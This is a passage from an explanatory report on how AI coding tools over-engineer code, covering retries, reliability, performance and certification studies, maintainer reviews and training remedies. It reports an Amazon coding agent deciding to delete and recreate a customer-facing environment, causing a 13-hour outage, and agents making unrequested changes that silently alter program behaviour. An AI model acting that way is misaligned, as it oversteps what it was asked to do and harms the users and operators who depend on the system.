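If the rate service stops responding, a 100-euro coat goes on sale for 100 yen, or about 60 cents at 160 yen to the euro. The page loads normally and nobody gets an alert, so the shop may notice only when it counts the day's takings. Without the fallback, Japanese customers would see an error page and an engineer would probably fix the fault within the hour. The fallback also hides programming mistakes, because `except Exception` catches a misspelled currency code as well as a network failure.

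### Retries inside retries

Retries that are each sensible on their own can do harm in combination. Suppose a shop's app calls an order service, which calls a stock service, which calls a database. The app and both services each make up to three attempts. If the database fails, the stock service calls it three times before reporting a failure. The order service tries the stock service three times, which makes nine database calls, and the app tries the order service three times, which makes 27.

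When *n* layers each make *k* attempts, they produce *k*ⁿ calls, so three layers with three attempts each produce 27. If the database failed because it was overloaded, it receives up to 27 times the usual traffic and can't recover. If each call takes a second to fail and the outer layers wait for the inner ones, the customer also waits 27 seconds for an error message. Retrying in only one layer would limit this to three calls and three seconds. A model that edits the stock service without opening the other two has no evidence that they already retry.

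### More parts that have to work

A program that needs several services at once is less reliable than any of them. A model asked to display a shop's opening hours could read them from the database that the shop already uses. It could also add a configuration service, a cache, a message queue and a permissions service. If each of the five parts works 99.9% of the time, they fail independently, and the page needs all of them, then it works

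0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995

of the time. Over a 30-day month, the expected downtime grows from about 43 minutes to about 3.6 hours. The sum doesn't apply to a part that the program can do without. If the page simply reads the database when the cache is down, a cache failure makes it slower but doesn't take it offline.

### Changes that nobody requested

Extra code can also break other code that relied on the old behaviour. For example, a shop might run a nightly program that reads the day's sales from a file and orders new stock. If the file is missing, the program stops with an error. A model fixing a date format also changes the reading function to return an empty list when the file is missing. The next time that happens, the program treats the day as having no sales, orders nothing and reports success.

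Goel and colleagues ran their scripts on the code blocks that weren't needed to pass any of the task's tests and found that 89% of them changed what the program did, for example by suppressing an error or raising one on an unusual input.

The developers' own fix often made the same change, so the 89% can't all be counted as faults. The worrying blocks changed something the developers had left alone, and SWE-bench Verified had roughly one such block for every four successful patches. Even then, an unrequested change causes a failure only if some user or program relied on the old behaviour, which the scripts don't test.

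### More for reviewers to check

A reviewer with ten minutes can spend five minutes on each line of a two-line fix, but only ten seconds on each line of a 60-line fix. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research in which the size of a change predicted defects (Nagappan and Ball; Kamei and colleagues) and larger changes took longer to review (Sadowski and colleagues). Larger changes also tend to address harder problems, so these findings don't prove that padding a small fix would make defects more likely.

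In their own experiment with planted bugs, the tests that agents added caught 73.2% of the bugs in code the task required but only 31.2% of those in code it didn't require. Some of the missed bugs may be harmless because the code around them never affects a result. Still, finding mistakes in the unneeded code depends more on the reviewer.

### When extra parts do help

Redundancy raises reliability when the backup doesn't fail at the same time as the original. If a shop has two payment providers that each work 99% of the time and fail independently, both are down only 0.01% of the time. But if half of each provider's downtime comes from a data centre they share, both are down about 0.5% of the time. The second provider then only halves the downtime, instead of cutting it to a hundredth.

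The same condition applies to retries. If one request in ten fails because of a random network fault, three attempts reduce the failures to one in a thousand. But if the service rejects a request because the password is wrong, every retry with that password will fail too. Pieces of code written by the same model can also share failures. A model that misunderstands a date format may repeat the mistake in the main routine, the fallback and the test.

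Errors also have to be visible to someone who can act on them. A shop that switches silently to its backup payment provider may run on it for months without knowing that the main one has stopped working. If the backup then fails, the shop has no working provider left. An alert when the switch happens prevents this.

The exchange-rate function could have a good fallback based on the same principle. It could use the last known rate for up to an hour, alert an engineer, and refuse to show a price after the hour is up. This takes more code than `rate = 1.0`, but the extra code is worthwhile because customers still see nearly correct prices and the fault gets noticed. Validation where data enters a system, such as the web shop's check on order quantities, follows the same principle because it stops the fault at its source and tells the sender.

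### Limits on time, memory and energy

A function that uses twice the necessary memory may never cause a problem on a large server. But a controller inside a motor or a medical pump has a fixed amount of memory, and it has to finish each calculation before the next reading arrives because even a correct answer may be useless if it is late.

Consider a device that measures temperature 1,000 times a second and smooths out noise by averaging the last eight readings. The code is in Python here for readability, though such a device would more likely run C:

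```python
recent = []

def smooth(reading):
    recent.append(reading)
    if len(recent) > 8:
        recent.pop(0)
    return sum(recent) / len(recent)
```

A more elaborate version also discards readings that are far from the long-run average:

```python
history = []

def smooth(reading):
    history.append(reading)
    typical = sum(history) / len(history)
    recent = history[-8:]
    normal = [r for r in recent if abs(r - typical) < 50]
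    return sum(normal or recent) / len(normal or recent)
```

On a test with 20 ordinary readings, which covers a fiftieth of a second, both versions return the same results. But the second version keeps every reading and adds them all up again each time a new one arrives. If one addition takes a ten-millionth of a second, then after 10,000 readings, or ten seconds of use, the sum alone takes a millisecond, which is all the time available before the next reading. If each reading takes up four bytes and the device has 64 kilobytes free, the memory is full after about 16 seconds. The second version may also discard the sudden jump in temperature that the device is there to detect.

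Added complexity can shorten a device's battery life even if the device meets every deadline. A sensor might wake once a second, drawing 10 milliamps while it calculates and 0.01 milliamps while it sleeps. If the calculation takes one millisecond, the average current is about 0.02 milliamps, and a 200 milliamp-hour battery lasts about 14 months. If extra checks stretch the calculation to five milliseconds, the average rises to 0.06 milliamps and the battery lasts less than five months.

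### Measured speed and memory use

Code from models does often run less efficiently than human code. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Performance analysis of AI-generated code*, collected programs from four coding tools and kept those that passed their tests. They ran each program and a human solution eleven times and discarded the first run. A program counted as a performance regression if it used significantly more time, memory or processor capacity than the human solution. These are the shares on EvalPerf, a set of 118 Python tasks that demand heavy computation, worked out from their counts:

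| Tool | Programs that passed | Slower | More memory | More processor use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 103 | 72% | 35% | 50% |
| CodeLlama | 97 | 74% | 44% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 91 | 77% | 38% | 52% |
| Copilot Chat | 109 | 75% | 36% | 57% |

On MBPP, a set of simpler problems, GitHub Copilot's programs were slower in only 17% of cases. The counts also don't show how much slower a program was. Li and colleagues counted only medium or large effects, but their measure of effect size reflects how consistently one program's runs took longer than the other's. A program that was always 2% slower would count, although few users would notice the difference.

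Over-engineering explains little of the inefficiency, which came mainly from badly chosen functions, wasteful loops, naive algorithms and poor use of the language. One task was to find a number's prime factors. The human solution stopped looking near the square root of the number, while DeepSeek-Coder's shorter, simpler program tried every candidate up to the number itself. For a prime close to a million, that means about a million steps instead of about a thousand.

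One of the eleven detailed causes matches over-engineering. Li and colleagues list it only for Copilot Chat, which sometimes put a trivial operation in a separate helper function, such as one that replaced a comma with a dot and converted the result to a number. Calling the helper repeatedly took longer than doing the work in place.

Warnings from a code analyser poorly predicted measured performance. On MBPP, the analyser flagged 8% of Copilot Chat's working programs for possible performance problems, the lowest share of the four tools. When the researchers ran the programs, 47% were slower than the human solutions, the highest share of the four.

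All four tools are now old, but newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. Kadam found no rise in efficiency with capability across current models. Kadam also describes a benchmark, EffiBench-X, on which models fell further behind human experts in Java, C++ and Go than in Python. This matters because programmers often choose C++ or Go when speed is important.

### Certification rules

Embedded software, which runs inside devices such as brakes and pacemakers, often has to satisfy formal rules. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, calls for developers to trace their code to requirements. A feature that nobody requested has no requirement to trace to, so the team has to either remove it or justify and test it.

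MISRA C is a widely used set of rules for C programs in cars and other safety-critical products. Öztop (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, asked six tools for fully compliant code. One task was to calculate a simple checksum. The other was to encode data with COBS, a method that removes zero bytes from a message so that a zero can mark its end. Each tool attempted each task three times. The checksum code averaged between 0.3 and 2.3 violations, but the encoder was harder:

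| Tool | Added a decoder nobody requested | Working programs out of three | Average violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 3 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes | 2 | 15.3 |
| Gemini | No | 3, one after a correction | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek | No | 2 | 9.7 |
| GitHub Copilot | No | 2 | 9.7 |
| Claude | No | 1 | 1.0 |

The unrequested decoders had mixed effects. ChatGPT used its decoder to check that encoded data came back unchanged, and all three of its programs worked. But in one of Microsoft Copilot's programs, the decoder added a stray zero, which made the program fail its check. All three violations of a rule on pointer arithmetic were also in decoders. Öztop calls this a critical safety issue because the program could read or write the wrong part of memory.

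About half of the violations in the encoding task were of Rule 15.5, under which a function should have only one exit. The tools often wrote functions that check for a problem at the top and return early if they find one, which many programmers find easier to read. The flat version of the delivery-fee function has four exits, so it would break the rule despite its lower cognitive complexity. Whether code counts as simple therefore depends partly on the rules it has to follow. Öztop's results list Rule 15.5 as advisory, so breaking it is less serious than a pointer error.

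This is a small student report with 36 files, and three attempts per task are too few to rank the tools. The violation counts aren't adjusted for length, which puts programs with a decoder at a disadvantage. The text and the reference list also name different versions of Gemini. Öztop compiled and ran the programs on an ordinary computer, so the report has no evidence about timing, memory or energy use on a real device. He also summarises an earlier comparison by Umer, who asked five models for checksum code under the C++ version of the rules. None complied fully at the first attempt, and total violations ranged from 13 for DeepSeek to 67 for Meta AI. Umer's comparison supports the finding that models struggle with these rules, but it also counts violations, which may never lead to failures.

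### What maintainers reject

The worked examples show how complexity can cause failures, but not how often it does. To find that out, researchers would need a record of failures in programs whose complexity they had also measured. Each field study below covers only half of this. Two measure code or people's judgement of it, so any conclusion about reliability is an inference. The others follow code after it enters a system but don't measure its complexity.

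METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches written by five models (METR, 2026). The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore expressed the models' results as a share of that 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' patches that had passed the tests.

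The reviewers chose a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder stresses that many of the rejected patches had functional errors. The tests had missed these errors, which would have made the patches unreliable at any length.

The code-quality category is closer to over-engineering, but it counts needless length and bad style together, so the number of patches that were simply too elaborate is unknown. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Claude models in the study. It also made unusually large edits in the repair experiment by Zhu and colleagues, which is consistent with this result, but a single model can't establish a link between edit size and code quality.

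METR also warns against reading the result as a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their patches after review. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. A maintainer's rejection stops a patch before it reaches users, so the study is better evidence of the work reviewers have to do than of failures in production.

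### Projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file. They compared changes in these projects with changes over the same months in 1,380 similar projects without Cursor, which removes trends that affected both groups, such as a general rise in activity.

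Projects added far more lines in the first two months, but the gain then faded. The rise in complexity lasted. On average, total cognitive complexity went up by 42%, and warnings from a code analyser went up by 30%. (One passage of the paper's discussion puts the rise in complexity at 25%.)

Most of that increase reflects larger programs, since more code usually means more total complexity. When He and colleagues accounted for the size of the codebase and its recent growth, projects with Cursor were about 9% more complex than comparable ones, with no significant difference in warnings. The 9% is the better estimate of how much Cursor complicated the code itself, but it doesn't show whether the extra complexity was unneeded, as the new features may have required it.

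The study also estimates how complexity affects later work. Holding other factors constant, it finds that the number of lines added in the following month varies roughly as

(complexity)^−0.718.

If complexity doubles, the output of new lines is multiplied by 2^−0.718, or about 0.61, a fall of 39%. The paper gives the fall as 64.5%, but that figure seems to come from 2^0.718 − 1, which is the increase if complexity halves.

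The study is decent evidence that complexity slows programmers down, but it isn't evidence about reliability, because it recorded no crashes, outages or user complaints. Half of the projects also had three contributors or fewer, and many may have lacked the review and testing that a company would require.

### A company that doubled its output

The best counter-evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied a mid-sized business software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, merged pull requests per developer had reached 2.09 times their earlier level, and about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The typical pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

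If the extra code had been seriously unreliable, developers should have had to undo more of it, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. The share that developers merged stayed flat, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, at least of the kind that people notice and reverse.

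Failures can increase even when the share of changes that are reversed stays flat. Reversals per developer grew to 1.4 times their earlier level, while total output per developer grew to 1.8 times. A team with 100 changes and three reversals a month would now have 180 changes and about four reversals. The rate per change is lower, but customers experience the total number of failures. Bug fixes grew faster than other work, to 2.6 times their earlier level, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones.

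Human review also declined over the same period. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%. With less human review, some faults may go unnoticed for longer, and He and colleagues say that their measures do not capture defects, incidents or maintenance problems.

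AI-written requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge, even after the researchers adjusted for size. In open-source projects, however, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' requests merged faster than human ones on average, perhaps because their scope was narrower. Requests from four of the five agents still drew more comments than human ones.

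Human review has fallen at more than one company, though the extent varies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written ones. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI most than with how reviewers treat AI-written code.

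### Amazon's outages

Press reports have linked several outages at Amazon to AI tools, the first in December 2025. According to The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a customer-facing system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed a person's mistake in setting access permissions and said the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions.

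In both versions, the agent or its user had overly broad permissions. Deleting an environment is drastic, but it doesn't involve complicated code, so this case provides little evidence about over-engineering.

In the second case, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* says one of them blocked checkout and account access for six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors.

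Amazon disputes that AI-written code caused the outages. It says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that its systems let an engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. Roytburg traces the problem to an AI agent that gave someone inaccurate advice from an old internal wiki.

None of these accounts names needlessly complex code as a cause of the outages. Futurism discusses them alongside a complaint about bloated AI-written code from Dorian Smiley, who runs technology at an AI software company, but offers no evidence that bloat caused them. The briefing note's phrase "high blast radius" comes closest to a claim about complexity. It means that a fault in one place affected many others, which can happen when a system's parts depend heavily on each other, but also when a simple mistake reaches a part that everything needs.

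## Whether instructions, pruning or training correct it

People can try to reduce over-engineering by instructing a model before it writes or by pruning the finished patch, and developers can train the model to write less. Each approach has worked in at least one experiment, and each has led to fewer correct solutions in another.

### Asking for a small change

The easiest remedy is to add a few words to the request. When Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to their plain request, the average excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131 and added cognitive complexity fell by 26.6%. The share of tasks passed rose by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.1), so the smaller edits didn't reduce correctness on these tasks.

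The effect varied between models:

| Model | Excess, plain request | Excess, with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High | 0.438 | 0.228 |
| GPT-5.5 High | 0.299 | 0.159 |
| Qwen3 235B 2507 (no reasoning) | 0.304 | 0.296 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 High | 0.075 | 0.059 |

The clause nearly halved the amount of code GPT-5.5 changed unnecessarily but had almost no effect on Qwen3. Even with the clause, GPT-5.5 changed about twice as much code unnecessarily as Claude did without it. Someone who wants small repairs therefore gains more from choosing a suitable model than from wording the request well.

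Stronger wording can have a larger effect. Zhu and colleagues tried several instructions on Qwen3-14B, a small model:

| Added instruction | Tasks passed | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 0.123 | 0.317 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 | 0.249 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 | 0.130 |
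| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 | 0.060 |

The three-line limit removed about four-fifths of the excess. It suits this experiment unusually well because no known repair touches more than two lines. If a bug needed ten lines, the same limit would push the model to leave out part of the fix or cram it into three unreadable lines. The differences in pass rate are only a few tasks out of 400 and may be due to chance.

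### Instructions for a growing program

A program that an agent keeps extending is harder to keep simple. Orlanski and colleagues tested two longer prompts on the SlopCodeBench problems with three OpenAI models. One, called "anti-slop", lists wordy and over-engineered patterns to avoid. The other, "plan-first", makes the agent write a plan before any code. These are the results for the anti-slop prompt:

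| Model | Erosion, plain → anti-slop | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

(Orlanski and colleagues give the largest reduction in erosion as a third in their abstract, 62.3% in a summary and 57.6% in the detailed results. The table supports the last figure.)

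The prompts lowered the starting level but mostly didn't slow the growth. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with, and on average quality still worsened by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The lower start is still useful, because at that rate a program that begins with a verbosity of 0.20 would take about 15 checkpoints to reach 0.40, and the longest problem in the benchmark has eight.

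The prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average, and GPT-5.5 passed 18 checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt, compared with 29 with the plain prompt. That drop may be exaggerated because the plain-prompt figures come from each model's best run, which tends to look better than a typical one. Lower erosion mainly reflects less under-design, not less over-engineering.

Kadam reports that asking for better code in prompts increased the number of issues that code analysers found, possibly because a model asked for quality writes longer programs, which contain more for an analyser to flag. A model can read "write high-quality code" as a request to add validation and structure, whereas "keep the original code" specifies what to leave alone.

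### Why a clause may fail on a whole codebase

In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) examined the patches of 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified and checked whether each system was instructed to make small changes.

| Instruction in the system's prompts | Changed lines compared with the developers' patch |
|---|---|
| Explicitly asks for a small patch | +209% |
| Implies it | +50% |
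| Says nothing about size | +191% |

Systems with an explicit instruction to keep patches small produced patches as large as those from systems without one. This is only an association, since the systems also use different models and procedures, and their designers may have added the instruction because the patches were already too long. A few systems with enormous patches can also dominate the averages. Still, the large effect that Zhu and colleagues measured on single functions doesn't appear in this comparison.

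Several things could plausibly explain the difference, though nobody has tested them separately. In the repair experiment, the model receives one nearly correct function, so it is clear what "the original code" refers to, and keeping it almost always leads to the right answer. In a codebase, the agent first has to work out which files to change. If it picks the wrong place, it may need a workaround there, which will be larger than the proper fix even if the agent keeps it as short as possible.

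An agent has even less guidance when asked for a new feature, because the code it should write doesn't exist yet. An instruction to preserve the existing program doesn't specify whether the new part should have one class or five. The instruction may also discourage the reorganisation that a growing program needs. An agent that takes it literally will add another branch to a 200-line function instead of reorganising it.

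The length of the task matters too. A model that repairs one function reads its instructions just before it answers. An agent may read dozens of files and test results between reading its instructions and making its last edit, and edits that each look small can add up to a large patch.

### Anthropic's instructions for Claude

Anthropic's documentation presents over-engineering as a habit that users can correct by prompting. In its prompting guide for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic warned that the model tends to create extra files, add unnecessary abstractions and build in flexibility that nobody requested. For users who see this, it suggested instructing the model to make only changes that are requested or clearly necessary, to check inputs only where data enters the system, and not to write helper functions for one-time operations.

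A later edition of the guide kept the warning and extended it to Claude Opus 4.6, although that model had one of the smallest excesses in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, at 0.060 with reasoning. The warning and the result can both be right, because extra files and unrequested flexibility are mostly a problem in new work, while the experiment measured repairs to short functions. The guide gives advice rather than experimental results, so it doesn't show how well the sample instruction works.

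In July 2026, Anthropic said it had cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The result suggests that the newer models don't need most of the guidance earlier ones received, at least for what those evaluations measure. It may also be worth retesting long lists of rules after each model release.

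It doesn't show that the newer models over-engineer less. If the evaluations mainly check whether tests pass, a patch that grew from two lines to 60 would get the same score. It also doesn't show that instructions about simplicity have no effect, since Anthropic may have kept a short, well-aimed one.

### Asking the model to check its own patch

If instructions don't prevent extra code, someone can try to delete it afterwards. Goel and colleagues gave each patch and its bug report to the model that wrote the patch or to a closely related one. The model had to justify every block of code and remove any it couldn't justify. They then compared the model's choices with the results of their stricter check, which uses the developers' fix as well as the task's tests.

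| | Unneeded blocks | Needed blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The model dropped | 813 | 425 |
| The model kept | 1,478 | 11,013 |

Precision is the share of deleted blocks that were unneeded, here 813 out of 1,238, or 65.7%. A method with low precision deletes useful code. Recall is the share of unneeded blocks that the method deleted, here 813 out of 2,291, or 35.5%. If recall is low, much of the unneeded code remains.

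Which matters more depends on what a wrong deletion costs. Let *P* be the precision, *s* the time saved by removing an unneeded block and *w* the time lost by removing a needed one. Deleting everything the method suggests is worthwhile if

*P* × *s* > (1 − *P*) × *w*.

At a precision of 65.7%, deleting everything the model flags is worthwhile overall as long as a wrong deletion loses less than about 1.9 times what a right one saves. If removing an unneeded block saves ten minutes of reading and maintenance, the limit is about 19 minutes. A wrong deletion may stay under that limit if it makes a test fail at once, but one that breaks refunds for a week does far more harm. It is therefore safer to have a reviewer treat the model's list as suggestions than to delete everything on it.

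The precision also depends on what counts as needed. It rises to 78.5% if a block is needed only when removing it makes the task's tests fail, and falls to 16.4% if a block is needed whenever removing it causes any change in behaviour that the researchers' scripts detect. A maintainer who wants only what the bug report requires would therefore accept most of the deletions, but someone who relies on everything the patch does would reject most of them.

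Among the blocks that no task test required, the models deleted 40.5% of those that differed from the developers' version but only 14.7% of those that matched it, although they hadn't seen that version. They can apparently recognise some of their own unrequested changes when asked about them. The deletions broke 1.8% of the patches.

### Deleting what the tests don't need

Tests can also identify code to delete. Goel and colleagues removed one code block at a time, ran the agent's own tests and the project's existing ones, and restored the block only if a test failed. Unlike the task's hidden tests, both sets are available to an agent working on a real project.

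| | Model checks its own patch | Tests decide | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches covered | 6,345 | 2,495 | 2,344 |
| Precision | 65.7% | 46.3% | 67.7% |
| Recall | 35.5% | 67.3% | 27.1% |
| Patches that still pass | 98.2% | 89.1% | 98.3% |

The tests found about two-thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of their deletions were wrong. By the formula above, pruning this way is worthwhile only if a wrong deletion does less than about 0.86 times as much harm as a right one does good. The precision figures for the tests and the models aren't strictly comparable, because about 12% of the blocks in the patches that the tests pruned were unneeded, against 17% of those that the models checked, and high precision is harder to reach when less of the code is unneeded.

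The errors come from gaps in the tests. In the voucher example, the agent fixed both the checkout page and refunds, but no test covered refunds, so pruning would delete that fix and refunds would still crash. Tests can also stop pruning from removing unneeded code. If the agent wrote a test for its unrequested handling of unknown voucher codes, removing that code would make the test fail, so pruning would keep the handling. In a simulation over nearly all the patches, the agents' own tests prevented the removal of 22.7% of the unneeded blocks.

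The 89.1% also makes pruning look safer than it is. The method never deletes a patch's last code block, and 1,468 of the 2,495 patches had only one, so pruning couldn't change them. The roughly 270 broken patches must therefore come almost entirely from the other 1,027, so pruning broke about a quarter of the patches it could change.

The method also needs a test command that still works when rerun. Most patches had none, and of the 6,724 that the researchers considered, only 2,495 qualified. Stopping the agent when its own tests first pass is simpler but barely helps, because most of the unneeded code is already there by then. It raised code necessity from 0.700 to 0.710 on the affected patches.

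### Rewriting the finished patch

Deletion can't simplify code that has to stay. Suppose an agent writes this to pass four security settings to a database connection:

```python
if ca:
    options["ca"] = ca
if cert:
    options["cert"] = cert
if key:
    options["key"] = key
if cipher:
    options["cipher"] = cipher
```

Each block is needed, because removing it loses a setting. But a loop does the same job with less repetition:

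```python
settings = {"ca": ca, "cert": cert, "key": key, "cipher": cipher}
for name, value in settings.items():
    if value:
        options[name] = value
```

Luo and colleagues built a system called RECAP that can make this kind of change, and they show a similar case with four connection settings. RECAP passes a finished patch, the bug report and the relevant code to a second model, which writes a shorter patch. The researchers trained this model, which has 27 billion parameters, on 5,540 examples. For most of them, a larger model added needless wrappers, special cases and comments to developers' concise patches, so that the smaller model could learn to remove them. Some examples were already concise and needed no change, which was meant to make the model less likely to cut code from every patch.

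They applied RECAP to the patches of four repair systems on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks:

| System | Tasks solved, before → after | Working patches broken | Failed patches repaired | Changed lines compared with developers', before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 254 → 258 | 27 | 31 | +18% → −10% |
| SWE-agent | 333 → 357 | 19 | 43 | +691% → +25% |
| Moatless | 354 → 350 | 28 | 24 | +133% → +5% |
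| OpenHands | 359 → 363 | 19 | 23 | +127% → −3% |

The patches shrank a great deal, and the number of solved tasks hardly fell anywhere. RECAP broke 93 of the 1,300 working patches, about 7%, but repaired 121 that had failed. For a team whose patch already works, RECAP might break it and has nothing to repair. In another mode, RECAP runs the tests and restores the original patch if the shorter one fails, which prevents losses on the benchmark. A project could do the same, but for a newly reported bug it wouldn't yet have tests like those the benchmark uses for grading.

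Some of the reduction may also be unwelcome. Luo and colleagues count changes to tests and leftover scripts towards a patch's size, so a patch may be shorter because it lost its tests, and the tests that agents add are often useful. The four systems used GPT-5 or earlier models. In the newer patches that Goel and colleagues studied, the median model changed only 9% more lines outside test files than the developers did, which leaves much less for RECAP to remove.

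The specialised training seems to have mattered. Luo and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten the same patches, and each system lost between 29 and 44 solved tasks. Their own model also cut too much at first, leaving an average of 293 tasks solved per system before any training and 276 after it had learned to copy concise patches. A further round of preference training raised the average to 332.

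Luo and colleagues say that this last round taught restraint by contrasting good patches with ones the model had cut too far. But they also describe the rejected patches as larger than the developers' patches, so it is unclear what caused the clear improvement.

### A reward for small repairs

Training the original model to write less would make later cutting unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues did this on a small scale with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts and training favours those with higher rewards. A repair that fails the tests gets −0.2. A repair that passes gets

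0.1 − *e*,

where *e* is its excess edit distance. These are four possible attempts at the same bug. The last column compares each reward with the group's average of −0.125, as GRPO does.

| Attempt | Excess | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the smallest repair | 0 | 0.10 | +0.225 |
| Fixes the bug and adds a check | 0.20 | −0.10 | +0.025 |
| Fixes the bug by rewriting much of the function | 0.40 | −0.30 | −0.175 |
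| Doesn't fix the bug | | −0.20 | −0.075 |

Training strongly encourages the smallest repair and slightly encourages the repair with the extra check, even though the second repair's reward is negative. It discourages the rewrite more than the failure, as it does any repair for which 0.1 − *e* is less than −0.2, so any with an excess above 0.3. In a function of 100 tokens, an excess of 0.3 is about 30 unneeded changes.

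Ranking a working program below a broken one seems perverse, and a user who needs the bug fixed today would object. The ranking could also teach a model to give up, because a model that can't find a small repair gets a higher reward for returning the faulty function unchanged than for rewriting it successfully. The model in the experiment doesn't seem to have given up much, since it fixed about as many bugs after training as before.

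### Training methods on unfamiliar faults

Zhu and colleagues compared this reward with three other ways of training the same model, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3. They planted one to ten faults in each training program, drawn from the 14 familiar kinds. They tested the model on those kinds and on 20 others, such as swapping `break` and `continue` or changing the separator in a joined string. They also checked its general ability on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, where it had scored 32.6% before training.

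| Training | Passed, familiar faults | Passed, unfamiliar faults | Excess, unfamiliar faults | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the known smallest repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Copying its own smallest working repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preferring its smallest working repair to its largest | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with the reward above | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

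Training the model to copy the known repairs gave the best result on familiar faults and the worst on everything else. The model had apparently learned to spot and undo fourteen particular mistakes, and it lost nearly half of its general ability. Its tiny excess on unfamiliar faults is weak evidence of improvement, because it covers only the minority of bugs that the model still fixed.

The true gap may be even wider, because some of the unfamiliar faults aren't very new. One swaps `min` and `max`, which is also an example of a familiar kind of fault, and another shifts the end of a range by one.

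Among the methods that still worked on unfamiliar faults, reinforcement learning produced about half the excess of the others, and it was the only method that didn't lower performance on LiveCodeBench. In a version of the experiment with exactly one fault per program, it cut the untrained model's excess from 0.089 to 0.024 while the pass rate stayed at about 75%. Preference training cut it to 0.013, but the pass rate fell to 64.0%.

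The habit also seems fairly easy to change. Zhu and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. With a large enough add-on, the model made edits almost as small as after full training. They conclude that minimal editing is mainly a style preference, not a new skill. This fits the effect of the prompt, since a model that can make small repairs when asked doesn't need to learn how.

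### Rewards for tests alone

The researchers also varied the reward. These results are for unfamiliar faults:

| What the reward measured | Tasks passed | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit size and cognitive complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |
| Tests and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

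When trained with the tests-only reward, the model over-edited almost four times as much as with the full reward, and it fixed fewer bugs.

The reward for edit size worked surprisingly well without any tests because of how the researchers made the tasks. The score compares a repair with the known smallest one, and when a bug is a single wrong token, the changes closest to that repair usually include it. On ordinary work, a model could earn a good score for size by changing nothing. Adding cognitive complexity to the reward didn't reduce complexity, perhaps because the measure is too coarse for bugs this small.

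### Real bugs in another language

The models had learned from planted bugs in Python, so Zhu and colleagues tested them on real Java bugs from Defects4J to see whether the habit carried over.

| Model | Bugs fixed, before → after training | Excess edit distance | Tokens edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 7.4% → 7.0% | 0.114 → 0.060 | 51.9 → 35.3 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 14.9% → 14.5% | 0.105 → 0.074 | 40.3 → 34.5 |

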